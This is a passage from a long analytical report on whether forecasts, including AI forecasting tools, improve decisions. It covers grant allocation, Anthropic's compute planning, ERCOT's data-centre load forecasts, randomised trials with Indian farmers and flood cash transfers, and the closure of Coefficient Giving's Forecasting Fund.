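| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four AI models alone | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had always answered 50%. According to Ming's notes, they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than challenge it. The nine who argued with the model did slightly better than the models alone. These nine had scored higher on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing other people's perspectives.

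Ming assigned access to AI but not the ways of using it, and classified people afterwards. The successful nine may simply have been better forecasters, so a grantmaker who adopts their style may not get the same results. The assigned groups differed much less. Averaged over all three styles, people with AI scored about 0.136, barely better than the 0.147 of people without it and far worse than the models alone. Team members also influenced one another, so the 77 people are weaker evidence than 77 independent forecasters would be. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

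If the pattern holds, an allocator who doesn't know a subject should usually leave the AI's probability unchanged. In a separate group of 30 people, Ming tested a model that responded with questions instead of answers. The people who would probably have copied an answer did no better than those without AI, and satisfaction with the model was very low.

Both experiments measured accuracy, and none of the participants had to divide a budget. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a study of a bakery business that used AI-assisted sales forecasts. The forecasts became more accurate and the shops threw away less food, but total sales fell, possibly because staff baked closer to predicted demand and ran out more often. A funder that uses accurate forecasts to avoid failed grants could likewise turn down some of its best opportunities.

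### When every funder asks the same model

A mistake by a popular AI forecaster could affect most of a field, whereas a mistake by one evaluator affects one funder. Had ten donors each researched the GPAI Policy Lab, one might well have discovered its chief executive's role in Brussels, but if all ten had used FutureSearch's tool, they would probably all have started from 11%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's policy of backing a lone enthusiast can't work if every evaluator gets an opinion from the same source.

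The loss is easy to calculate. If n forecasts have errors of equal variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten independent forecasts each have an error variance of σ², their average has an error variance of a tenth of σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 82% of σ², so asking ten advisers is only slightly better than asking one. AI forecasters from different brands aren't necessarily independent, because many use the same few language models and read the same news. On ForecastBench, 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price.

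The experimental evidence is less worrying so far. Schoenegger and colleagues didn't find consistent support for their hypothesis that AI advice would make people's forecasts more alike and so make their combined forecast less accurate. However, their participants could ignore the assistant and had no reason to think it was as good as a superforecaster. People may defer more as the tools' track records improve.

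AI safety funders face a particular risk that their forecasting tools will all make the same error, because AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 the best AI and human forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, in 2026. Telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't fix this because, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's researchers, the model then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow. If the tools underestimate progress, they may undervalue every grant that prepares for a fast transition, and a donor who consults three of them will get similar estimates from each.

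Widespread use would also make the forecasts less reliable. The forecast probability if a donor gives ControlAI nothing includes the chance that someone else funds it. If every donor sees ControlAI at the top of the same list, they may all offer it money, and most of their grants will add less than the forecast 31 points. If they all expect someone else to pay, it may get nothing. Donors could avoid both outcomes by telling each other what they plan to give before running the tool.

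Access to AI forecasters is spreading quickly. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Autocast, a Metaculus tool that lets anyone request a forecast on almost any question. Low prices also make it cheaper to find where forecasters disagree. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows the probabilities and reasoning of three AI forecasting companies, including FutureSearch, next to those of experts and the Metaculus community. A funder could make the same comparison for its own applicants, with staff writing down their estimates first so that the AI forecasts can't influence them. At FutureSearch's price, three systems would cost about $10 per proposal, and staff could spend their time on the proposals where the forecasts differ most.

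## AI companies and power grids: building capacity before demand is known

A funder that misjudges a $1 million grant can do better with the next one. A company that needs a data centre has to commit far more money a year or two before it opens, when the company can only guess how many customers it will have. If it orders too much capacity, it may go bankrupt paying for chips and electricity that earn nothing, but if it orders too little, it has to turn away paying customers. Grid operators have a similar problem with power lines, except that a shortage can cause blackouts.

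### The capacity rule

The standard rule for such choices is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let s be the cost of being one unit short and e the cost of having one unit too many. Another unit of capacity is worth building as long as

(chance that demand exceeds capacity) × s > (chance that it does not) × e

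The buyer should therefore build up to this quantile of the demand forecast:

s / (s + e)

A quantile of 0.8, for example, is the level that demand has an 80% chance of not exceeding.

Suppose a company thinks that demand will grow 3 times with probability 0.25, 10 times with probability 0.5 and 30 times with probability 0.25. How much it should build depends on its costs:

| Cost of shortage to cost of excess | Quantile | Growth to build for |
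|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 0.2 | 3 times |
| 1:1 | 0.5 | 10 times |
| 4:1 | 0.8 | 30 times |

Every row uses the same forecast, with a best guess of tenfold growth. If the company builds for that guess, its expected losses from shortage and excess are 17% higher than necessary in the first row and 30% higher in the last. Building for the forecast's average, 13.25 times, would not be right in any row. The company needs the whole distribution because its costs determine which part matters.

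These ratios also determine which new forecasts are worth paying for. At 4:1, the company should cut its order from 30 times to 10 times if the chance of thirtyfold growth falls below 20%. At 1:1, it can ignore any news that leaves that chance below 50%.

The rule assumes that every unit of excess costs the same. That is reasonable for newspapers, but a company that buys far too much computing capacity may go out of business before it can average out its losses over many years.

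### What Anthropic feared, and what happened

In early 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the risk of buying computing capacity to match forecast revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold each year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion a year of computing capacity to match. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. If the growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill.

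"If you're off by a couple years, that can be ruinous," he said. A company can lose everything if its timelines are badly wrong, whereas a funder in Cook's spending model loses tens of percent of its impact.

Better AI timelines would have been of limited help to Amodei, because he was much less sure when customers would pay for powerful AI than when it would arrive. He had a hunch that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to two years away, and was very confident that it would come within ten. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Patel objected that someone who expects such powerful AI so soon should want as much capacity as possible, if only to do more AI research. Amodei replied that the extra research would be worth something, but that the company might go bankrupt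 first.

Amodei also gave some deliberately simplified figures for an AI company's finances, in which $50 billion of computing capacity for customers supports $150 billion of revenue. On those figures, the company loses $2 of profit for each dollar of capacity it is short, and at most $1 for each dollar of excess capacity. The ratio is 2:1 and the quantile is two thirds, which in the example above means building for tenfold growth. The company has reason to build more than this because it can use spare capacity to train new models, but also reason to build less because it could go bankrupt. The risk of bankruptcy seems to have mattered a lot to Amodei, who said that Anthropic had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for the full tenfold growth.

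Demand then grew faster than that. At Anthropic's developer conference in May, Amodei said revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualised basis, and that this was why the company was short of computing capacity. VentureBeat quotes him as saying Anthropic had tried to plan for tenfold growth, while CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* (2026) quotes him at the same conference as saying it had planned for anything from a little growth up to tenfold. The second version fits better with what he told Patel, so tenfold was probably the top of Anthropic's range rather than its best guess.

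The miss was also smaller than it looks from the two numbers. An annualised rate assumes that one quarter's growth continues for a year. Growing 80-fold in a year means roughly tripling each quarter, while growing tenfold means multiplying by about 1.8 each quarter. So at the end of March, demand was about 70% above the tenfold path. It would have reached eight times that path only if the same growth had continued until December.

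Anthropic responded by renting capacity from a competitor, in what Fortune (2026) called an unlikely partnership with Elon Musk. Blockport's *Anthropic Says 80x Growth After Taking Over Colossus 1* (2026) reports that the company took over Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built for Musk's AI company xAI, with more than 300 megawatts (MW) of power and 220,000 Nvidia chips that would become available within weeks. If a company can rent like this, a shortage only means paying a higher price and losing some customers while it waits, so it can order less in advance. But it can't count on finding capacity to rent, because its competitors usually need their own machines when demand for AI surges.

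Anthropic had also arranged for up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity from Amazon and, from 2027, another 3.5 GW from Google and Broadcom. Together these are nearly thirty times the size of Colossus 1. Much of that capacity will arrive later, so Anthropic again has to guess future demand.

The shortage doesn't show that Anthropic ordered too little. In the example, a company with a cost ratio of 1:4 should build for threefold growth, knowing that it has a 75% chance of running short. Amodei had told Patel that he accepted some risk of having more demand than Anthropic could serve. Judging the decision would require the probabilities and costs that Anthropic used at the time, which it has not published.

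Amodei says the forecast changed how much his company ordered. Part of him wondered whether tenfold growth would continue, and he bought less than that growth would require because he had considered what would happen if it didn't. This is only his account, and nobody outside the company knows what it would have ordered without the forecast. Competitors that bought more are a poor comparison because they have different customers and different access to money. Amodei had the impression that some of them "have not written down the spreadsheet", but as a competitor he is not a neutral judge.

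### How Texas discounts requests for power

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the main Texas grid, supervised by the state's Public Utility Commission. It doesn't own power lines or plants, but its forecasts influence which lines utilities build and help investors see when the state may need more generation. Data-centre developers ask their local utility for a connection, and the utility reports the request to ERCOT.

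Requests for power are a poor forecast of demand, because developers may ask for more than they need, or apply at several sites when they plan to build at one. A 2023 Texas law nevertheless required the regulator to consider expected demand from customers who had not yet signed a connection agreement. Under the rules that followed, ERCOT had to accept a letter from a utility officer as sufficient evidence of this demand. In one year, the utilities' forecast of data-centre growth by 2030 rose from 29.6 GW to 78 GW.

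In April 2025 Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, told ERCOT's board how the operator would discount these figures:

| Adjustment | Past results behind it |
|---|---|
| Assume that new large customers start 180 days late | Those due to start in 2022–2024 were about 220 days late on average |
| Count data centres at 49.8% of the power requested | Data centres due to start in 2022–2024 used 49.8% |
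| Count customers supported only by an officer's letter at 55.4% | By February 2025, 55.4% of such demand due in 2024 was in service |

The second and third adjustments multiply. If a data centre requests 100 MW and has only a letter, ERCOT counts it as 27.6 MW.

The base rates behind these discounts come from little data. Butler's (2025) *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* shows that the data centres connected by February 2025 had used at most 1,397 MW of their approved 2,805 MW, which is also 49.8%. The discount for data centres is therefore probably based on those sites, which add up to less than 1% of the requests ERCOT has now.

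The discount could also be too large, because new data centres take years to fill up. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, reports that average power use at 54 data centres on the Texas grid rose from 20% of the approved amount in the first 1,000 days to 30% by 2,000 days.

Multiplying every request by a past average also has a subtler problem, because it gives only a single best guess. If a missing power line costs much more than an idle one, then under the capacity rule planners should use a forecast well above that guess. ERCOT used a higher forecast for planning lines than for reporting on reserves, although its published reasons do not mention the relative costs. According to ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), the regulator let it count signed contracts in full when planning lines, drop the 180-day delay and discount only the demand supported by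 letters. The resulting forecast had a peak of 150–156 GW in 2031, compared with 218 GW in the utilities' own forecast.

The discounts therefore changed the demand ERCOT planned for by more than 60 GW, roughly two thirds of the most power Texas has ever used at once. Few of the forecasts in the earlier sections had such a visible effect on a decision. Their effect on which power lines Texas builds is less clear. ERCOT could show it by running its planning study on the forecasts with and without the discounts and publishing the difference.

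### The 2026 forecast that few believed

In April 2026, ERCOT published a new forecast, made with the required method, that peak demand would reach 367.79 GW in 2032, about four times the record (*Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast*, ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT's chief executive immediately said that he expected demand to be lower. By then, developers had requested 445.8 GW (ERCOT, 2026), but 321 GW of this was for projects that had submitted none of the required studies.

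ERCOT offered the regulator two ways to correct the forecast. It could update the historical discounts using requests for sites that were due to be operating by March 2026, or it could count only the projects that qualified for "Batch Zero", a new procedure in which ERCOT studies many large connection requests together. Mature projects would count as "Base Load", and less advanced ones would wait for the study or for a later batch. In its monthly report for June, ERCOT (2026) expected just over 100 GW to qualify as either Base Load or ready for study.

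ERCOT preferred the second option, and the regulator chose it in June, partly because the industry had examined the Batch Zero rules more thoroughly. Counting projects that have met real conditions makes sense, particularly since the old discounts come from a time with far fewer requests. But the forecast is then partly a plan, because ERCOT helps decide which projects get power. If demand in 2032 matches the forecast, ERCOT may have predicted well or may have connected the projects on its list.

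Forecasts for the coming summer are easier to check. Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) reports that the method based on requests gave a peak of up to 112 GW for 2026, which ERCOT cut to 90–98 GW. In May, ERCOT's *2026 Summer Weather and Operations Outlook* (2026) forecast a peak of 92.2 GW. Demand reached a record 91.1 GW on 22 July, about 1% below the May forecast. This supports the decision to cut the 112 GW figure, but it is a weak test of the discounts for data centres. ERCOT expected demand from large customers to grow by only about 1.7 GW between May and September, so the weather mattered much more.

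Even careful forecasts cover a wide range over longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues, working with ERCOT staff, checked a sample of planned data centres against permits, satellite images and interviews with developers. Installed capacity in the region was 10.2 GW in 2025, including cryptocurrency mines. They forecast 35.8 GW for 2027 in their main case, 39.4 GW in the high case and 19.4 GW in the low case. The low case differs mainly in assuming projects start one or two years later, so a delay of that length would cut the 2027 figure almost in half. A planner still has to decide how likely each case is before using the capacity rule.

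### The audit and the pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and paused approvals until the audit was complete. POWER magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that connection requests had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. Abbott wrote that the total was more than five times the state's record demand and could endanger the grid.

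ERCOT expected less than a quarter of that demand to get through even the first stage of Batch Zero, so Abbott was citing a number that ERCOT itself did not treat as a forecast. The number may still have influenced his decision, but he also complained that some data centres had ignored a mandatory survey of their water and power use, and local opposition to new projects had been growing all year. Nobody can tell from his letter whether he would have ordered the pause if the official figure had been 100 GW.

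The audit has two parts. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* explains that ERCOT is checking the claims that projects of 75 MW or more made to qualify for Batch Zero, and can remove a project that made a materially false claim. ERCOT is also asking every data centre and cryptocurrency mine of 25 MW or more that has not yet started drawing power, including those outside Batch Zero, about its owners, water use, tax breaks and effects on neighbours. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects had responded by early December. ERCOT was due to finish the audit by 10 December and discuss it with the regulator a week later.

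The first part should make later forecasts more accurate by removing projects that were never serious. A 2025 law should do the same by requiring developers to make a financial commitment and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes draft rules under which a developer that withdraws would get back only 20% of what remains of its deposit after the utility's costs. A request is better evidence of future demand when the developer would lose money by abandoning it. If these rules work, discounts based on past requests will be too large for the requests that remain.

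In the short term, though, the pause delayed the long-term forecast, because the regulator had just based it on the Batch Zero classifications, and ERCOT could not publish those when they were due on 7 August. Expecting the new numbers within weeks, ERCOT had already skipped its May report on reserves and dropped its 2026 transmission plan. The regulator had rejected the historical discounts, which were available immediately.

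The pause will also make it harder to learn from the forecasts. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office. If demand in 2028 turns out far below what developers requested, the requests may have been inflated or the state may have stopped projects that would otherwise have gone ahead. Outsiders could begin to tell these explanations apart by following individual projects, but by early December the developers of only six of more than 400 projects had said they were willing to publish their answers to the audit.

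## Controlled studies of what people do when they are given forecasts

Nobody can rerun the summer of 2026 with a lower demand forecast to see whether Abbott would still have paused data centres. The nearest substitute is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who gets a forecast and compare their choices with those of people who didn't get one. No one appears to have published such a trial with AI funders. The best evidence on how forecasts change choices comes from farmers waiting for rain and aid agencies preparing for floods.

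### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana must decide what and how much to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. A late monsoon shortens the growing season. In past years when the monsoon came three weeks late, farmers harvested 2.7 to 4.5% less rice and 6.9 to 11.5% less cotton from the same land. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether farmers would do better with a forecast of the arrival date about 40 days ahead.

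The trial covered 250 villages, with about five farmers from each. The researchers offered the forecast in 100 villages, insurance against a bad monsoon in 50, and nothing in the other 100. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, the forecast method had been right in each of the previous ten years, and in about 73% of years when tested on the past fifty. Before giving out any forecasts, the researchers asked all the farmers when they expected the monsoon to arrive. They asked again a few weeks later, and after the harvest they recorded what each household had invested, produced and consumed.

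Some farmers expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others. The forecast was for an average arrival date, so it was bad news for farmers who expected an early monsoon and good news for those who expected a late one. The table compares farmers in the forecast villages with farmers who had similar initial expectations in the villages offered nothing. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the forecast had no effect.

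| Expected monsoon | Meaning of the forecast | Change in farm investment |
|---|---|---|
| Early | A worse season than expected | −0.08 standard deviations (p = 0.256) |
| Average | No news | None |
| Late | A better season than expected | +0.31 standard deviations (p = 0.001) |

The cut among farmers who expected an early monsoon could be due to chance, but the difference between them and farmers who expected a late one almost certainly isn't (p < 0.001). Averaging across all farmers gives a rise of about 0.08 standard deviations, which obscures most of the forecast's effect.

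The farmers also seem to have ended up better off. Food consumption per person was 7% higher in the forecast villages (p = 0.040), and a welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048). The 95% confidence interval for the index runs from almost zero to about 0.12, so the true gain may be tiny. Farm profits are harder to interpret because floods hit many of the villages in July. Among farmers who escaped the floods, J-PAL reports that profits rose by about $493 for those who had expected a late monsoon and fell by $341 for those who had expected an early one, though both figures are imprecise. Some farmers in the second group may have put their effort into other businesses, so their lower farm profits don't mean that the forecast hurt them.

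The trial covered one season, and the forecast was correct. Suppose the method is wrong in 27% of years, and a wrong forecast does as much harm as a right one does good. The average gain over many years would then be (0.73 − 0.27) × 0.06, or a little under 0.03 standard deviations. The average gain would fall to zero if a wrong forecast did 2.7 times as much harm as a right one did good.

The trial's registration, *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, 2025), describes the forecast group as having an opportunity to buy the forecast. The results therefore probably measure the effect of offering the forecast, including to farmers who turned it down.

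### Cash before a flood

In July 2020 the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, sent money to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh because forecasts showed an extreme flood coming. Under rules it had agreed in advance, staff would start checking lists of recipients when the chance of a one-in-five-year flood within ten days exceeded 50%, and would send the money when the five-day forecast put the river 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The money arrived about a week before the water peaked in the recipients' own villages. After the previous severe flood, in 2019, money had taken 100 days to arrive.

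*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,803 households that the agency paid with 2,235 on the same lists that it couldn't pay because they had no working account with the mobile-money company it used. Ten to twelve weeks later, about 84% of the paid households with children had given the children at least three meals the day before, compared with 80% of the unpaid ones. Based on the standard errors in the paper's appendix, the 95% interval for the difference is about 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher in the paid households, which were also 11% more likely to have prepared for the flood, for example by moving their livestock.

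This wasn't a randomised trial. The paid households had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no data on anyone's earlier income. The comparison households also got no money from the agency, which is a bigger problem for judging the forecast. Their children might have eaten just as well as those in the paid households if the agency had paid them on some arbitrary date. The payment may also have served as a warning, since recipients were 5% more likely to report receiving a warning. Pople and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the information from that of the cash, or compare early cash with cash sent after the flood.

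Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) made the second comparison in *Fast Action for Floods*. They gave every household the same flood warning and all households within a country the same amount of money, and randomised only the payment date.

| | Nepal, 2022 | Bangladesh, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 138 | 300 |
| Payment per household | $115 | $41 |
| Early payment | Mostly within two weeks after the peak | Two days before the peak |
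| Late payment | About six weeks after the peak | About a month after the peak |

A third group in Bangladesh had to wait two months. In the first survey, when only the early group had its money, that group's life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher (standard error 0.05), and its score on an index of desperate measures to make food last was about 7% lower. These early results show only that having the money made people better off.

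The second survey took place after the late group's payment. The early group's food consumption score was 0.9 points higher than the late group's, on a base of 48 (95% interval −0.4 to 2.2). If paying early merely moved the benefits forward, the late group should have been ahead, because it had fresh money. In Bangladesh, the early group was also still eating better than households that had received nothing yet. Early payment therefore seems to have given households several better weeks without any detectable harm later.

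It is less clear how much of this gain required a forecast. In Nepal the first payments went out two days after the peak, so an agency with a river gauge, a list of households and available funds could have done about as well by reacting quickly. The forecast was necessary in Bangladesh, where the money arrived before the peak. In both countries, part of the benefit probably came from the preparation that made fast payment possible.

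Both studies also cover only floods that happened. An agency that pays before a flood will sometimes pay for nothing, and it should accept that risk if

(chance of a flood) × (gain from paying early) > (chance of no flood) × (loss from a false alarm)

Suppose paying early makes the money 20% more valuable if the flood comes. If a false alarm wastes half the money, the agency should wait until the chance of a flood exceeds 71%. If it wastes only a tenth, the threshold falls to 33%. Pople and colleagues point out that money sent in error still goes to poor households, which mostly spend it on food, so the lower threshold is probably more realistic. An AI funder that hires twenty people for an emergency that never comes might waste a much larger share of its money.

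### Research findings for officials and investors

Most experiments with government officials have given them research findings instead of forecasts. A finding can inform a forecast, but it only describes what happened in an earlier study. Someone who wants to act on it still has to predict whether the same thing would happen in another place.

Jonas Hjort and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one of them, they told mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The result is impressive evidence that information can change policy, but the advice was very simple. A mayor who believed the research knew what to do, whereas a funder who moves its median date for AGI from 2045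 to 2035 still has to work out which grants to change.

Other experiments suggest that officials may misread the numbers. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that officials changed their minds more after results that were better than they expected than after worse ones, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell found that American federal officials valued programmes with much larger effects only somewhat more highly. The officials became more sensitive to effect size when they saw two programmes side by side, or had help converting costs and effects into a common measure. Funders could present forecasts the same way, by showing the gain per dollar from two grants side by side.

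The same gap between beliefs and choices appears among investors. In *Return Predictability, Expectations, and Investment* (Andries, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), participants forecast an asset's returns and then invested in it. When they thought the signal they saw was useless, they invested as if they only half trusted their own forecasts. Charoenwong and Tomar's research on seasonal weather forecasts, which included a survey of 1,095 managers, found that the guidance companies issue also often doesn't fully reflect the forecasts available to them.

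*Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked the real investments of a group of online bank customers. Researchers told half of them that past stock market returns barely predict future returns. Months later, shares crashed at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Among customers who had originally believed that falling prices tend to recover, those who had received the information bought significantly less stock than those who had not. As with the Indian farmers, the effect depended on people's prior beliefs.

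### Forecasts of which policy works better

Nicholas Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied forecasts that an allocator could use directly. He collected predictions from 863 academic experts about the effects of policies in seven large randomised experiments, then checked how often the experts picked the better of two policies. Individual experts were right 65% of the time, compared with 86% for the average forecast of 30 experts.

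An allocator who chooses between two policies by tossing a coin will be right half the time. If the better policy always beats the worse one by the same amount, following one expert's advice gains an average of 15% of that amount over a coin toss, and following the crowd's advice gains 36%. Otis could score causal forecasts because each experiment had measured the policy's effect, which a single foundation can't do with its own grants. But no one in his study had to choose a policy, so it doesn't show whether officials would have followed the crowd's advice.

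In comments under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Vivalt wrote that averaging even five forecasts gives much of the benefit, so a funder may not need 30 experts. In her own work, averaging cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remainder by another 60%, which would leave about 16% of the original error.

The table places the main studies on the four levels of evidence.

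| Study | Accurate? | Used? | Changed a choice? | Better results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burlig and colleagues | Yes | Yes, beliefs moved 26% closer to the true date | Yes | Probably, by a small amount |
| Pople and colleagues | Yes | Yes, to time payments | Yes, the agency paid earlier | Yes, compared with no cash |
| Christian and colleagues | Both floods came | Yes, to time payments | The trial set the dates | Yes for some weeks, and no worse later |
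| Hjort and colleagues | Finding, not forecast | Yes | Yes | Adoption alone can't show this |
| Vivalt and Coville | Finding, not forecast | Yes, with biases | Not the question | Not the question |
| Toma and Bell | Finding, not forecast | More with help | Only stated values | Not the question |
| Otis | 86% for crowds | No | No | Only if someone had followed the crowd |

Only the monsoon trial both used a forecast with a known record of accuracy and measured, by randomised comparison, how the forecast affected people's beliefs, choices and welfare.

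### What carries over to AI funding

The monsoon comes every year, so researchers could test the forecasting method on fifty past seasons and tell farmers how well it had done. AGI will arrive at most once, so a funder can't check how often a forecaster has been right about it. Farmers also found out within weeks whether the forecast was good, while a funder may not find out until it has spent the money. The farmers heard the forecast through a research organisation that the researchers chose for its good reputation, whereas AI funders get conflicting dates from groups that each have some credibility.

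Many farmers also make similar decisions, and one farmer's choice of crop hardly affects the next village, so a trial can compare hundreds of households. There are far fewer large AI safety funders, and each one's grants affect what the others do.

Some AI forecasts are much more like weather forecasts than others. Questions about next year's benchmark results, or about whether a grantee will publish a safety test within a year, come up repeatedly and resolve fairly soon, so a forecaster can build a track record on them. The trials are therefore better evidence about forecasts of individual grants than about AI timelines.

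Funders would probably also differ in their responses as the farmers did. Suppose two funders see a median date of 2036 for AGI. One had expected 2030 and slows its spending, while the other had expected 2045 and speeds up. Total spending might not change, and an outsider who looked only at the total would conclude that both had ignored the forecast. Anyone who studies funders should record their beliefs before showing them a forecast, as Burlig and colleagues did with the farmers.

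Funders could copy the flood trigger without waiting for a trial. The World Food Programme did the slow work of choosing recipients and arranging how to pay them before the danger was certain. A foundation could similarly decide now to release an extra $5 million to named security projects if AI systems can complete week-long software tasks by a certain date. Putting the rule in writing would also leave a record of what the forecast changed. The foundation should also write down the harm a false alarm would do, since that determines how confident the forecast needs to be.

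### A trial for grantmakers

In the same 2026 comments, Vivalt wrote that she was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making. She said at least a couple of large institutions were looking for forecasts, but didn't specify the trial's sample, outcome measure or date, or say whether any AI funder would take part.

A funder wouldn't have to wait for her results. It could randomise proposals instead of funders, since there are many more of them:

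1. Someone outside the funder writes a milestone for each proposal. A forecaster estimates the chance of reaching it with and without the grant, and a third party keeps all the estimates sealed.
2. The grantmaker reads each proposal and records the same two probabilities, along with a provisional grant.
3. A lottery picks half of the proposals. The grantmaker sees the forecasts for those and spends equal time taking a second look at the others without them.
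4. The grantmaker records a final grant for every proposal.
5. Two years later, reviewers who don't know which group a proposal was in judge what each project achieved, whether or not it got the money.

The second look is necessary because people often change their minds when they think again, and the funder might otherwise credit the forecast with changes that came from spending another twenty minutes on the proposal. For a similar reason, Christian and colleagues gave every household in their study a warning.

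The other half of the proposals have sealed forecasts, so the funder can calculate for every proposal how far the forecaster's estimate of the grant's effect differs from the grantmaker's own. If forecasts influence decisions, grants should rise where the forecaster is more optimistic than the grantmaker and fall where the forecaster is less optimistic, mainly in the group whose forecasts the grantmaker saw. This test can reveal an influence even if the average grant stays the same.

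A funder could test whether forecasts change its decisions in one large funding round. Suppose grantmakers reverse 5% of their decisions after a second look alone and 20% after seeing a forecast. The funder would need about 75 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the decisions are independent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had over 200 applications in 2026. Its evaluators already draw value curves, so it could save their curves from before and after they see a forecast and use the software to calculate how the grants would change. At the prices FutureSearch paid, the AI forecasts would cost less than $1,000.

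Showing that the new choices are better is much harder. The trial would need about 8,700 proposals to detect an improvement in results of 0.06 standard deviations per proposal, the size of the welfare gain in India. Most of those proposals would be uninformative, because the grantmaker would have made the same decision without a forecast.

It would help to add a second lottery whenever a forecast reverses a decision, with a coin toss determining whether the funder follows the provisional decision or the final one. If forecasts reverse 15% of decisions, a gain of 0.06 per proposal amounts to 0.4 per reversed decision, and about 200 reversals would be enough. That would take roughly 1,300 proposals with forecasts, which several funders could collect over a few years. The reviewers would have to subtract the value of the money from each result, or they would give no credit to a forecast that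 stopped a wasteful grant. They should also compare funded projects with unfunded ones, not just check whether the funded ones reached their milestones.

Some problems would remain. A grantmaker who sees many forecasts lower than their own may also become more pessimistic about the proposals shown without forecasts, which would make the forecasts look less influential than they are. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other would prevent this, but would require more proposals. Each group should also have its own budget, so that money added to a proposal in one group doesn't come out of the other. Grantmakers who have written down a provisional decision may also be reluctant to change it.

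This design would not work for AI timelines, because every proposal in a round faces the same timeline. The bank experiment is a better model. A donation platform could ask thousands of donors when they expect AGI, show a random half of them an expert panel's forecast, and track their giving over the next year. It could then measure whether the forecast changed their donations, and whether donors who had expected different dates changed their giving in different directions, but not whether the donations did more good, because AGI would arrive on the same date for every donor.

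## Coefficient Giving closes its Forecasting Fund: the dispute over whether the tools earned their cost

Vivalt mentioned her planned trial during an argument about whether philanthropists should pay for forecasting at all. Coefficient Giving, which had funded much of the work described in earlier sections, had just closed its Forecasting Fund. Most people who defended forecasting run, fund or sell it themselves, and several agreed with part of the criticism.

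### Two years as a separate programme

Open Philanthropy's AI governance team handled its forecasting grants until the funder made forecasting a separate focus area. Tereick (2024) announced the change that February in *New Grantmaking Program*. He led a team of two, whose main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. The team would support projects that got decision-makers to adopt forecasting and projects that produced accurate forecasts on questions that might influence those decision-makers. Tereick wrote that the team did not yet know which type was most promising. It would also keep funding research and the forecasting community, because he thought forecasting could not have much impact without them.

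In December 2025 a Coefficient Giving newsletter announced a call for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and sound reasoning. According to its *Request for Proposals*, the funder planned to spend $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February the funder announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals, but expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund ended on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as its AI fund.

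Neither notice gives a reason for the closure. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published on 12 March, doesn't mention it. He reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 and that nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026. He also writes that the organisation has historically tried to spend so that an extra dollar does about as much good in any of its funds. A funder following that rule would cut even a useful programme if the money could do more good elsewhere, so the closure alone doesn't show whether forecasting worked.

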